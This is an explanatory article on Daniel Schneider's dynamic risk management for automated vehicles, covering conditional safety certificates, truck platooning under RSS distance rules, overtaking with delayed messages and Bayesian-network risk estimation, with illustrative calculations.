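# Daniel Schneider on dynamic risk management for automated and connected vehicles

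## The problem with worst-case safety and Schneider's proposal

Daniel Schneider is a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, where he manages Dependable Systems, one of the institute's three divisions. He and a changing group of colleagues have developed dynamic risk management (DRM), in which a system assesses risk and its own safety capabilities during operation and adapts its behaviour to both. An automated car with DRM would slow down when the road is wet or the view is poor, and otherwise drive at a normal pace. The usual alternative is a car that always drives as if it were in the worst conditions its engineers could foresee.

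*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) gives the general account of the scheme. A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software controls physical processes, such as a car, a tractor or a robot. Schneider wrote the paper with Jan Reich and Rasmus Adler, both of IESE, and Peter Liggesmeyer, IESE's executive director.

### Safety engineering at design time

Carmakers settle most safety questions at design time. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety. Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute in Munich, summarises this in its slides (2022) as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may come from a random part failure or from a design error present in every car of the series.

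Engineers start with a hazard and risk analysis. They pair a malfunction, say a brake system that brakes hard without cause, with driving situations such as a car park, a country road, or a motorway with traffic close behind. For each pair, they grade how badly people could get hurt, how often cars are in that situation, and how well the driver or others could still prevent the accident. These grades determine the safety integrity the brake system needs, meaning the degree of confidence that a safety function works as specified. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, the strictest. Unwanted full braking on a busy motorway can reach ASIL D, while the same fault in a car park would rate far lower. The engineers then develop the brake system to the highest rating from any of the situations, regardless of where the car is later driven.

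The grade for preventing the accident assumes that someone is driving. Under SAE J3016, the common classification of driving automation, the driver supervises the car continuously at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. Schneider and colleagues note that many doubt this works in practice, because today's sensors may not see far enough ahead to give a distracted driver time to return to the task. At levels 4 and 5 no driver has to be ready to take over, which they consider the cleaner concept. In *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture*, Feth, Adler and Schneider (2018) had already argued that the established standards suit stand-alone systems under manual control. Without a driver, the software has to determine whether a particular bend in the current weather requires a lower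 speed.

### What a fixed worst case costs

Engineers can fill the gap with worst-case assumptions, fixed design-time values that apply whatever the actual situation. An everyday case shows the price. A car on a motorway must be able to stop before the tail of a traffic jam. Suppose that its sensors detect a standing car at 100 metres and that its software needs half a second to react. At speed v and braking deceleration a, the car needs this distance to stop:

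0.5 v + v² / (2a)

On dry asphalt a car can brake at about 8 m/s², and the formula permits about 130 km/h. If the engineers set a to 4 m/s² because the road might be wet, the limit drops to about 95 km/h, even when the road is dry. (These round numbers are illustrative and do not come from Schneider's papers.) A human driver would slow down in the rain and speed up again afterwards.

Sometimes worst-case assumptions reduce a vehicle's availability instead of its speed, and it stops or never sets off. *Dynamic Risk Management for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project description from RRLab, the robotics laboratory at the university in Kaiserslautern, attributes "unacceptable availability" to worst-case risk assessments, and largely to overly conservative assumptions about how nearby people and machines will behave. For example, a shuttle that treats every passer-by as about to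 step into its path will hardly move.

Passengers seem to notice the effects of worst-case assumptions. In pilot studies by German carmakers, people found autonomous vehicles mostly slow and hesitant, according to a 2023 Fraunhofer press release that appeared as innovations-report's *On the road with autonomous vehicles*. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that strict worst-case assumptions would also make it impossible to develop such systems at reasonable cost. These sources all come from institutes that develop the remedy, so their account of the problem calls for some caution. It follows from the arithmetic that fixed assumptions make vehicles slower, but only trials can show how much slower in real traffic, because that depends on how often the actual situation is milder than the assumed one.

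### Two kinds of awareness and one loop

While it is operating (at runtime), a vehicle can measure much of what engineers cannot know at design time, such as the grip of a particular road on a particular day. Schneider and colleagues therefore propose moving part of the safety work from the engineering office into the vehicle.

For this the vehicle needs two abilities, which they describe as awareness. It has to estimate the risk of the current situation and of what it intends to do next. It also has to check its own safety-related capabilities, meaning whatever helps it avoid an accident or make one less severe. The technical means range from simple checks to elaborate inference, and the word "awareness" does not imply anything mental.

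Both abilities belong to a loop that software researchers call MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge. Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* describes the loop as a way to do at runtime what engineers used to do at design time. One part of the software monitors the rest, determines whether a change would help, plans it and carries it out. The knowledge consists of models, which safety engineers using DRM still have to build and check before the vehicle drives.

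The analysis step in DRM has two components. Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) estimates how dangerous the current situation and the intended behaviour are. It treats the vehicle as a black box, selects the features of the surroundings that influence risk, projects them into the near future and rates the result. Dynamic capability assessment (DCA) checks what the system and its partners can currently do safely. Its inputs include the health of the vehicle's own components, the weather, and information from other vehicles about their safety properties. Dynamic risk control (DRC) then uses both assessments to choose the safe behaviour that performs best.

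The vehicle needs both assessments because how dangerous a fault is depends on the situation. A degraded rear sensor matters little on an empty road but a great deal during a lane change in dense traffic. Schneider and colleagues argue that a vehicle that computes both can tolerate certain faults while the risk is low, and can keep driving where a conventionally engineered one would have stopped.

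All of this runs alongside the nominal function, the ordinary driving software that perceives, plans and acts. DRM does not handle all of safety, because the nominal function may well have its own safety rules, such as the formal distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). DRM adjusts parameters in those rules that would otherwise keep their design-time values.

### Rain on a motorway

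Suppose the car from the braking example is driving at 130 km/h on a dry motorway when it starts to rain. In the monitoring step, the car detects the rain with its rain sensor and measures slightly more wheel slip and less contrast in the camera image. It may also receive a warning from a car further ahead.

For the analysis step, Schneider (2022) showed what DCA could look like for emergency braking in the January 2022 talk *Safety-critical systems with Machine Learning component*. With a friction coefficient above 0.9 and enough brake force, the car is guaranteed to stop within 10 metres. Between 0.7 and 0.9 the guarantee is 20 metres, and below 0.7, or in heavy rain, there is none. The slide gives no speed and has letters in place of confidence values, so it only illustrates a format. Suppose DCA finds that the car in this example can now brake at 6 m/s² and detect a standing vehicle at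 80 metres. DRA meanwhile registers dense traffic, brake lights in the distance and spray that delays everybody's reactions. Continuing at 130 km/h has become dangerous, since the car would need about 127 metres to stop.

In the planning step, DRC calculates the highest speed that both results allow, which is about 101 km/h by the stopping formula. It might also widen the gap to the vehicle ahead or rule out a lane change. The nominal function then receives the new limits and slows the car down, and the loop begins again. The speed limit rises when the road dries and falls further if the rain grows heavier, perhaps below the 95 km/h of the fixed design, whose engineers allowed for poor grip but not for reduced visibility.

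None of this requires optimism about what lies ahead. The car still prepares for a traffic jam at the edge of its view, but it no longer prepares for a soaked road while the road is dry. That is the central claim of DRM: the system acts on the worst case of the current situation, not of all possible situations. The logic fits into a few symbols, although Schneider and colleagues use none. Let S be the set of all situations that the engineers considered, and S(o) the smaller set that is compatible with the current observations o, including whatever could develop within the next seconds. If r(s) is the safety margin that situation s demands, then

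fixed design: margin = max r(s) over all s in S

DRM: margin = max r(s) over all s in S(o)

Because S(o) is a part of S, the second margin cannot exceed the first. The two are equal when the sensors provide no useful information.

Under DRM, if the sensors mistake a wet road for a dry one, the true situation lies outside S(o) and the margin is too small. The fixed design does not have this problem, because it never needs to recognise rain. DRM thus improves performance but adds a dependence on perception and on the models behind the assessments. Schneider and colleagues respond by having high uncertainty in perception lower the assessed capability or raise the assessed risk, so that the vehicle becomes more careful. The term "worst case" is also somewhat flexible. Fraunhofer IESE, in *Functional Safety*, promises "an acceptable residual risk" together with the best possible performance, and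 once a risk model works with probabilities, somebody has to decide which unlikely events the vehicle may disregard.

### From dynamic safety management to DRM

The idea of safety models that a system evaluates at runtime is older than DRM. Schneider and Mario Trapp published a paper on the subject in 2009, and Schneider's 2014 dissertation is on conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which offer guarantees that hold only while stated conditions are met. The bibliography dblp lists both works under *Daniel Schneider 0001*.

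In *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018) combined monitoring, runtime safety models and self-adaptation in one conceptual framework and applied it to a single car. Their reasons were much the same as in 2024, namely that automation, cooperation between systems and artificial intelligence all bring uncertainties that established methods handle badly. At the same conference, Feth and colleagues presented an architecture for DRA that calculates collision risk, reports a confidence level for the result and keeps working after a fault.

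Trapp had moved from IESE to Munich at the start of that year, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*. Researchers were soon using two names for closely related ideas. Weiss and Trapp kept "dynamic safety management" in their 2019 paper. Schneider, in Kaiserslautern, had used "dynamic risk management" in the title of a 2018 paper with Fábio Leite and Adler about cooperating medical devices rather than cars.

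In January 2022, Schneider spoke about machine learning in safety-critical systems to Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, a group of researchers in dependable computing. He presented DRM as one of several approaches. He drew it as a safety supervisor next to the nominal function, with boxes for behaviour risk, safety capabilities, system limits and residual risk, and matched the institute's methods to parts of the drawing. He told the group that there was no silver bullet for systems with machine learning and no commonly accepted state of practice. The 2024 paper keeps the structure, places it in the MAPE-K loop and devotes more space to cooperation between systems from different manufacturers.

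In an interview for Fraunhofer IESE's magazine, *Verlässlichkeit von Systemen* ("Dependability of systems"), Schneider said the aim is for systems to assess the actual situation instead of acting on worst-case estimates, and then do only what safety requires.

The 2024 paper reappeared, with the same abstract, as a chapter of *Engineering Safe and Trustworthy Cyber Physical Systems* (2026), Martin Fränzle's edited volume of essays in honour of Werner Damm. Schneider's newer work also includes more traditional design-time engineering. *Model-Based Dependent Failure Analysis* (Schneider, Sorokos et al., 2026), written with two Bosch engineers, presents a method for finding failures that depend on one another and so undermine a safety concept. Such failures also matter for DRM, because its assessments rely on the same perception as the nominal function.

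### The limits its authors state

Schneider and colleagues call DRM a vision and a framework for organizing various methods, and say it is not a one-size-fits-all solution. They write that "we are still just at the beginning" of integrating the parts. Their paper describes building blocks and an architecture but reports no trial of the complete system.

Several of the gaps they name are central to the scheme. Researchers do not yet know which factors in a traffic scene matter for risk, or how to combine them into one criterion that separates safe from unsafe, both for the next second and for the next several minutes. The boundary between DRA and DCA also needs care, because a fogged camera can both lower the assessed capability and raise the assessed risk. A system that counted the problem twice would bring back some of the caution that DRM is supposed to remove. Vehicles from different manufacturers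 also lack common formats and protocols for exchanging safety information. Without that information, a vehicle has to return to worst-case assumptions.

Approval is also unresolved. Fraunhofer IESE, which offers DRM to its customers, notes that there are no established standards yet for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. The organisers of a 2023 session at DATE, a European conference on electronic design, asked whether it would even be reasonable to let algorithms determine integrity levels at runtime. Under ISO 26262, engineers make that judgement at design time.

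## Connected trucks and overtaking

Vehicles that cooperate by radio depend on equipment in other vehicles that their own engineers have never examined. Two trucks from different manufacturers may each be safe alone and still form an unsafe pair, for example because the rear truck relies on speed readings that arrive late or contain errors. Schneider and colleagues regard this dependence as a bigger obstacle than the radio link. Engineers can usually design around the known weaknesses of a link, but they have no established way to find out which guarantees hold for another company's vehicle. Schneider developed the conditional certificates in his 2014 dissertation, called ConSerts, for such cases, and IESE has worked with them for more than ten years.

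### How a ConSert works

An ordinary safety certificate covers a product under one fixed set of assumptions, while a ConSert offers several guarantees of different strength, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands on partner systems, such as a speed reading with a limited error. Others require runtime evidence from the vehicle's own monitors, such as a check that the brakes work. The conditions are linked to the guarantees by Boolean logic, using combinations of AND and OR.

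Safety engineers prepare all of this at design time. Safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies check the argument behind the guarantees by hand before issuing the ConSert, as with a conventional certificate. During operation, the software only determines which conditions hold and selects the best guarantee they allow. Because this logic is simple, Schneider and colleagues expect engineers to be able to develop it to a high safety integrity with ordinary methods. They are less confident about DRA, which may need AI-based models.

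The emergency-braking guarantees in Schneider's 2022 slides form a small ConSert. Monitors for the brake system, the vehicle platform, the environment and the radio link supply the evidence. With μ for the friction coefficient between tyre and road and F for the maximum brake force, the condition for the strongest guarantee is:

stop within 10 m: μ > 0.9 AND F > 15,000 N AND ...

The dots stand for further conditions that Schneider left open. The two he gives are consistent, since a force of 15,000 N slows a 1.7-tonne car at about 8.8 m/s², which is also the most its tyres allow at a friction coefficient of 0.9. Such a car would stop in 10 metres from about 48 km/h, not counting reaction time. If part of the brake system failed and F dropped to 10,000 N, the car would lose this guarantee even on a dry road.

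The guarantees come in steps, so a car must still assume the worst case within each step. A car that measures a friction coefficient of 0.89 needs barely more road than at 0.91, but it falls under the next guarantee and must plan with 20 metres instead of 10. Finer steps would improve performance, but somebody has to justify and check every additional guarantee. Schneider and colleagues suggest that more powerful versions could calculate with probabilities, which would probably make them harder to certify.

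A combination of safe systems is not automatically safe, so when several systems cooperate, one of them has to be assigned responsibility for the whole. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a tractor and a round baler, a towed machine that rolls hay or straw into bales. The baler can take control of the tractor's speed and steering. In their example, the manufacturers have agreed that the maker of the baling application is responsible for the entire cooperation. The maker cannot inspect every tractor, so its engineers turn each possible cause of harm outside the baler, such as a fault that makes the tractor accelerate, into a demand. In the field, the tractor and any extra sensors first determine their own guarantees and pass them to the baling application. The application then determines what it can guarantee and may, for instance, lower the maximum speed.

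### A platoon of two trucks

Trucks in a platoon drive close together to reduce air drag and save fuel. Human drivers react too slowly for such short gaps, so software has to control the following truck. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works through the safety engineering for a platoon of two trucks, in which a human drives the leader and the platooning system controls the follower's speed.

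They took their definition of a safe gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The follower must be able to stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still accelerating. Let v_F and v_L be the speeds of follower and leader, ρ the follower's reaction time and a its greatest acceleration during that time. Let b_F be the braking deceleration that the follower achieves at the very least, and b_L the hardest braking of the leader. The safe distance is

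d = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + ρ a)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the follower covers before it brakes, and the third its braking distance. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance. The reaction time of the leader's driver does not appear, because the motion of the platoon stays the same until that driver brakes.

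A hazard exists whenever the actual gap between the trucks is smaller than the safe distance d. Reich and colleagues rated this hazard ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, in the worst situation, so the safety goal of never violating the safe distance has the same level. They then looked for everything that could make the calculated distance too small. For each cause, engineers can either assume and justify a worst-case value or measure the actual value with a monitor that meets the hazard's integrity level. Reich and colleagues propose 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of gravity, as an example of a worst-case value for the leader's braking. They monitor the speeds of both trucks. In one variant they also measure the communication delay and keep a worst-case value only for the follower's computing time.

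The results go into a digital dependability identity (DDI), a set of linked models containing a system's safety claims and the evidence for them. The trucks carry a much smaller runtime version, made up of ConSerts and the monitors that supply them with evidence. Each manufacturer can therefore certify its own trucks in advance, without knowing which other trucks they will meet on the road.

Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for the platoon's safety because only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state if the radio link fails, and they do not want to rely on the leader's driver for that. The leader provides its speed, which its own sensors can measure much better than the follower can from behind.

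The follower guarantees a small safe gap if the communication delay stays below 300 milliseconds, if it can determine its own speed reliably, and if the leader guarantees that it overstates its speed by no more than 2 km/h. If the leader can only guarantee a limit of 4 km/h, the follower still offers a medium-quality guarantee, with a larger gap. Otherwise, safe platooning is impossible.

The leader can guarantee 2 km/h as long as it can use both the wheel speeds from its electronic stability system and a calculation from the engine speed. If the wheel-speed measurement fails, the leader relies on the engine speed alone and can guarantee only 4 km/h. This no longer meets the follower's condition for the small gap, but it does meet the condition for the larger gap, so the trucks stay together further apart. If the engineers had certified only one configuration, the platoon would have had to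 split up.

A delay below 300 milliseconds seems achievable. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, a paper by Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues for a June 2026 conference, describes a test at a public junction in Braunschweig, where roadside computers planned the paths of two automated cars. The time from a car's message to the arrival of the planned path was 49.1 milliseconds at the median and 68.9 at most, and no planned path was lost in transmission. As in the platoon, the receiving vehicle made the final decision. Each car checked the path and had its own backup in case the link broke. However, the team tested under favourable conditions and did not deliberately interrupt the link, so the figures are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a crowded motorway.

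### What each measurement is worth

Reich and colleagues demonstrate an engineering method and report no road trial, but the formula shows roughly how much their guarantees could help. The values below are illustrative. Both trucks drive at 80 km/h, the follower accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s² or more, and the leader brakes at up to 9.81 m/s² except in the last row. A reaction time of 0.4 seconds could consist of the 300-millisecond limit plus 100 milliseconds for the follower's computer and brakes.

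| Reaction time | Assumption about the leader | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | exact speed | 51.5 m |
| 0.4 s | exact speed | 35.0 m |
| 0.4 s | speed overstated by up to 2 km/h | 36.2 m |
| 0.4 s | speed overstated by up to 4 km/h | 37.4 m |
| 0.4 s | exact speed, braking at 6 m/s² at most | 19.0 m |

An overstated speed would make the follower expect the leader to need more road to stop than it really does. The follower therefore subtracts the possible error from the reported speed. Losing the wheel-speed measurement adds only 1.2 metres to the gap, less than an extra twentieth of a second of reaction time would add, so it would be wasteful to break up a platoon for it.

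The last row shows a much larger gain, which comes from the leader's maximum braking, a variable that Reich and colleagues leave at its worst case. A heavily loaded truck may brake far less sharply than 9.81 m/s², and a follower with this information could cut the gap almost in half. But the follower would need a guarantee that the leader cannot brake harder than a certain value. Manufacturers are not usually asked for this, since brakes normally have to reach a minimum.

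### Whether fixed RSS parameters are too cautious

RSS applies to automated driving in general, not only to platooning. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS mathematically formalises the duty of care from tort law. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic, distinguishes dynamic parameters, such as current speeds, from static ones, such as reaction time and braking limits. The static parameters keep their values throughout a driving scenario, and these are the ones DRM would change.

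Engineers have considerable freedom in choosing the formula's parameters. One example in the introduction uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, this gives a gap of about 61 metres. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses 0.6 seconds, 5 m/s², and 6 and 8 m/s², which gives about 48 metres. Its braking limit for the follower comes from "halber Tacho", a German rule of thumb that drivers should keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs that the RSS safety conditions are optimal, which suggests that getting a shorter gap requires changing the parameters.

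Schneider and colleagues argue that fixed parameters can make a car overly cautious without necessarily making it safer. They cite a 2021 study by Naumann and others of RSS parameters for car-following on German motorways, and conclude from it that human drivers violate the RSS rules quite often. They therefore want DRM to adjust the parameters.

Frequent violations are rather weak evidence that a rule is too strict. They may also mean that people follow too closely and usually get away with it because the driver ahead seldom brakes at full force. The number of violations also depends on what researchers assume. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), drivers in German merging traffic kept less than a safe distance about 8% of the time. This safe distance was similar but not identical to the RSS distance. Violations were much more frequent than in an earlier study,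 according to the paper because the newer calculation included a reaction time. Still, the observations suggest that a car with strict fixed parameters would leave larger gaps than the traffic around it, and that other drivers might move into them.

### When a smaller gap is safe

The proposal to adjust the parameters must meet a stricter standard than comparison with human drivers. A smaller gap is safe only if the vehicle measures the relevant condition reliably and can respond as fast as that condition can worsen.

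Suppose both trucks are driving at 80 km/h on a wet road. The follower can brake at 4 m/s² and assumes that the leader can brake at no more than 5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and the same acceleration as before, the formula gives a gap of about 24 metres. But if the leader has reached a dry stretch and can brake at 8 m/s², the trucks need a gap of about 42 metres. The follower is then about 18 metres too close, even though it correctly measured the road under its own wheels.

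Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how RSS copes with such variation. They agree that allowing for the worst case can severely restrict what a vehicle may do, and add that sometimes even this does not guarantee safety. Conditions that change during hard braking are especially difficult, because it is too late for a truck to choose a larger gap once the leader has begun an emergency stop.

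How fast a condition can change therefore matters as much as how well the vehicle measures it. A truck's mass changes mainly when somebody loads or unloads it, so a measurement at departure stays useful for most of the trip. Friction can drop within a metre, for example on an icy bridge, so the follower would need a warning from further ahead to prepare. The radio delay can also jump suddenly, but the platoon can tolerate this if the follower calculates its gap with the full 300 milliseconds instead of the current delay. The follower then has time to notice and respond when the messages stop.

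After the wheel-speed failure, the follower needs 1.2 metres more distance, and gaining even that takes more than four seconds if it slows down by 1 km/h. A careful designer would include this distance from the start or show that the leader's speed error cannot grow that quickly.

Reliable measurement is probably the harder requirement for friction. Monitors that check speed measurements are already common in vehicles, but a friction estimate based on camera images and machine learning would need the same ASIL D integrity if the gap depended on it. Schneider and colleagues call it an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based models can be as effective as those for conventional software.

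Learning the limits from observed behaviour raises a similar problem. *SafeCast* (2025) presents a model that predicts the movements of other road users and infers their acceleration and braking limits from their past trajectories instead of using static RSS thresholds. Limits inferred this way make sense for predicting what road users will probably do, but they would be a risky basis for a safety margin, because a driver who has braked gently for an hour can still brake hard.

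### Overtaking with uncertain messages

Trucks in a platoon can settle into a steady gap, but an overtaking car has to decide within seconds, using messages from vehicles it has only just encountered. Grobelna, Zacchi and colleagues (2021) studied highway overtaking in *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers*. The work comes from Fraunhofer IKS, and Schneider is not an author. Their method calculates at runtime how uncertainty in the wireless channel affects risk, then looks for the best trade-off between safety and the functionality that remains after the car has taken measures to reduce the risk.

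An old message can make overtaking dangerous. In an illustrative example, with figures that do not come from the study, a car needs four seconds to pull out while another car approaches from behind in the faster lane. The last message gave the other car's position and speed, but that car may have accelerated at up to 3 m/s² since then. If the message is a tenth of a second old, the other car could end up about 1 metre further forward than with a brand-new message. If the message is two seconds old, the difference is 30 metres. A fixed design that allows for delays of two seconds has to keep those 30 metres free every time. A car with access to the actual delay can use smaller gaps while the link is good and wait when it is bad.

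To work out the risk from these distances, the car must also estimate how likely a long delay is, how likely the other driver is to accelerate, and how severe a collision would be. Grobelna and colleagues report that their approach improved the system's utility while ruling out unacceptable risks. They do not quantify the gain in their summary, and their evaluation covers only one manoeuvre and only uncertainty from the radio channel.

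The gain also depends on whether the car estimates its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose each vehicle sends ten messages a second and one in ten gets lost. If the losses were independent, two seconds of silence would practically never occur. In real traffic, a truck between the two cars can block twenty messages in a row, and a model that ignored this would greatly underestimate the risk of the manoeuvre. Schleiß, who co-wrote the overtaking study, later returned to this issue with other colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS. Their *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) classifies DRM schemes by their utility and by how well engineers can assure them. It identifies precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in improving utility.

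Other researchers are working on how vehicles get and share information. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses a safety argument and simulated scenarios to compare automated driving with and without hazard data from outside the vehicle. It too identifies delay, packet loss and uncertainty as key limitations of shared perception. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) treats the vehicles' motion as fixed and uses the risk of a collision to determine which vehicles get priority on a crowded radio channel. Grobelna and colleagues do the opposite, adapting the manoeuvre to the state of the channel.

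## Predicting risk from context with Bayesian networks

Most road users send no messages, so an automated car has to infer what they will do next. Signs in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, can show that the car ahead is about to brake. This gives the automated car more time to respond than if it detected the braking from motion data. Fraunhofer's SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) framework predicts risk from such signs. Schneider presents it as part of DRM, but he did not co-author the papers that introduced it.

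### Metrics that leave out the situation

SINADRA builds on the doctoral work of Patrik Feth at IESE. In *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, Feth (2020) argues that engineers cannot analyse everything an autonomous system might do, because it has to cope with situations nobody anticipated during development. He therefore moved the assessment to runtime. Schneider and colleagues explain that he left out road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the interactions between road users because his risk metrics had to work in many situations.

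A typical metric of this kind is time to collision (TTC), the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. TTC assumes that both vehicles keep a constant speed, while an enhanced version assumes constant acceleration. According to *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (Feth, Akram and colleagues, 2018), the ISO standard for forward collision avoidance uses thresholds for both metrics.

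Suppose that a car follows another at 100 km/h with a gap of 40 metres. The gap is not shrinking, so TTC is infinite. Then the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s². TTC falls to 2 seconds only after 2.2 seconds of braking, when the rear car can no longer avoid a collision, even by braking at 8 m/s² immediately. The enhanced version gives a much earlier warning, falling to about 3.2 seconds after half a second of braking. But neither metric indicates any risk before the braking starts.

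Feth and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate risk directly from camera images. They recorded about 110,000 images in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and labelled them with the inverse of the time headway, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. This treats the other vehicle as stationary, and they acknowledge that it overestimates the risk. In one of their examples the network estimated 0.38 when the correct value was 0.36, but in another it estimated 0.39 when the correct value was 0.75. The labels depended only on distance and speed, so training did little to make the network use the other context in a street scene.

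### What the surroundings can reveal

In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) set out to add the context that Feth had left out. They wanted a runtime monitor that imitates how people judge risk with uncertain knowledge and helps a vehicle balance residual risk against driving performance when the situation is milder than the worst case. In four pages, they outline how engineers could build and check such monitors for different operational design domains, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive.

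In *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, Wolf (2024) describes a motorway scenario in which distance rules alone fail. An automated car follows another car at the safe distance given by RSS. The car ahead approaches a broken-down truck in the same lane, does not brake, and changes lanes at the last moment. The automated car is then at an unsafe distance from the stationary truck.

Wolf gives no figures, but the RSS formula gives an idea of the scale of the problem. In the earlier example, the safe gap at 100 km/h was about 61 metres. A stationary truck has no braking distance to subtract, so the required distance rises to about 109 metres. If the car ahead swerves 10 metres before the truck, the automated car has 71 metres left. It would have to brake at about 6.4 m/s² to stop in time, instead of the 4 m/s² assumed for the original gap.

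A fixed rule could solve this by requiring a gap of 109 metres behind every car, which is another worst-case assumption. Alternatively, the vehicle could slow down early when there are hazard lights further ahead or other vehicles are leaving the lane.

Wolf expects the objection that the engineers in this example specified the safety function badly. He replies that adding special cases is not enough, since a specification will always be incomplete. His reply also applies to SINADRA, because people choose which signs the model includes, and a sign they didn't think of has no effect on the result. He also notes that decisions based on context still depend on uncertain perception.

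### From a situation to a risk estimate

SINADRA uses Bayesian networks to connect context with behaviour. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second, and each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Together the tables determine the probability of any complete situation:

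P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × ... × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

When the car observes some of the variables, it can use this formula to update the probabilities of the others.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the concept into an open-source Python program, with some of the funding coming from an Intel research institute. The program works in four steps:

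1. It detects the class of situation, for example that the car is following another one towards a pedestrian crossing. The class narrows down which signs matter.
2. A Bayesian network predicts what the other driver intends to do, such as brake or keep going.
3. The program generates a distribution of possible trajectories, since a driver who intends to brake may do so gently or hard.
4. It assesses the risk that these trajectories pose to the automated car.

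In simplified form, and leaving out how severe a collision would be, the result is

risk = sum over all intents of P(intent | observations) × P(collision | intent)

The third step determines the last factor. Suppose two cars are driving at 50 km/h, 11 metres apart, and the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² after half a second. The rear car avoids a collision as long as the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If one braking manoeuvre in ten is harder than that, braking by the car ahead leads to a collision with probability 0.1.

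Reich, Wellstein and colleagues demonstrated the program in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle ahead would brake. They offer this as an example of how to use the software, so it mainly shows that the four steps work together. It cannot establish that the probabilities are right, because simulated drivers brake when they are programmed to. If the network shares the simulator's assumptions, its predictions will look good even if real drivers behave differently. A proper test would compare predictions with recordings of real traffic. For example, drivers should brake in about a fifth of the cases where the network gives braking a probability of 0.2.

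### A small network with illustrative values

A network with three variables is enough to show the calculation. A pedestrian at the crossing influences whether the car ahead brakes, and braking influences whether a collision occurs. The car ahead brakes with probability 0.6 if a pedestrian is there and 0.05 if not. The camera is unsure and gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.3. The probability of braking is then

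0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215

With a collision probability of 0.1, as in the example of the two cars at 50 km/h, the risk is 0.0215. A worst-case design, which assumes that the car ahead will certainly brake, gives a risk of 0.1, almost five times as high.

| Assumption | Probability of braking | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 0.215 | 0.0215 |
| Drivers brake with probability 0.9 if a pedestrian is there | 0.305 | 0.0305 |
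| Drivers brake with probability 0.2 if no pedestrian is there | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Pedestrian certainly there | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Braking certain | 1 | 0.1 |

The third row shows the effect of a wrong conditional probability. Perhaps there is a speed camera behind the crossing, and drivers often brake there even without a pedestrian. The true risk is then about 50% higher than the estimate, and a car that is allowed to keep its speed while the risk is below 0.025 would wrongly keep it. This error matters more than an equally large one in the probability that drivers brake when they see a pedestrian, because the network gives the case without a pedestrian a weight of 0.7.

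Mistakes in perception can be worse. If a pedestrian is standing at the crossing and the camera still outputs 0.3, the car underestimates the risk by a factor of almost three.

The network also allows inference from effect to cause. If the car ahead brakes, the probability of a pedestrian rises from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.215, or about 0.84. The automated car can therefore use the behaviour of a driver with a better view to estimate whether there is a pedestrian it can hardly see.

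A large reduction in estimated risk does not necessarily make the car much faster. Suppose that only 2% of braking manoeuvres are harder than 9 m/s². A car that assumes certain braking could then reach about the same risk as the network's estimate by keeping a gap of 12.3 metres instead of 11. The context would save only 1.3 metres here. It would save more if hard braking were more varied or the speed higher. (All these risks are far too high for real traffic, where two collisions in a hundred approaches would be a disaster.)

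### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers can take the probabilities from experts or learn them from data. For learning from data, Schneider and colleagues cite a 2021 master's thesis by Marc Wellstein, a co-author of the SINADRA software. He developed a network that predicts lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. These recordings can show what drivers tend to do before changing lanes, but they contain no pedestrian crossings, so a network for city streets needs other data.

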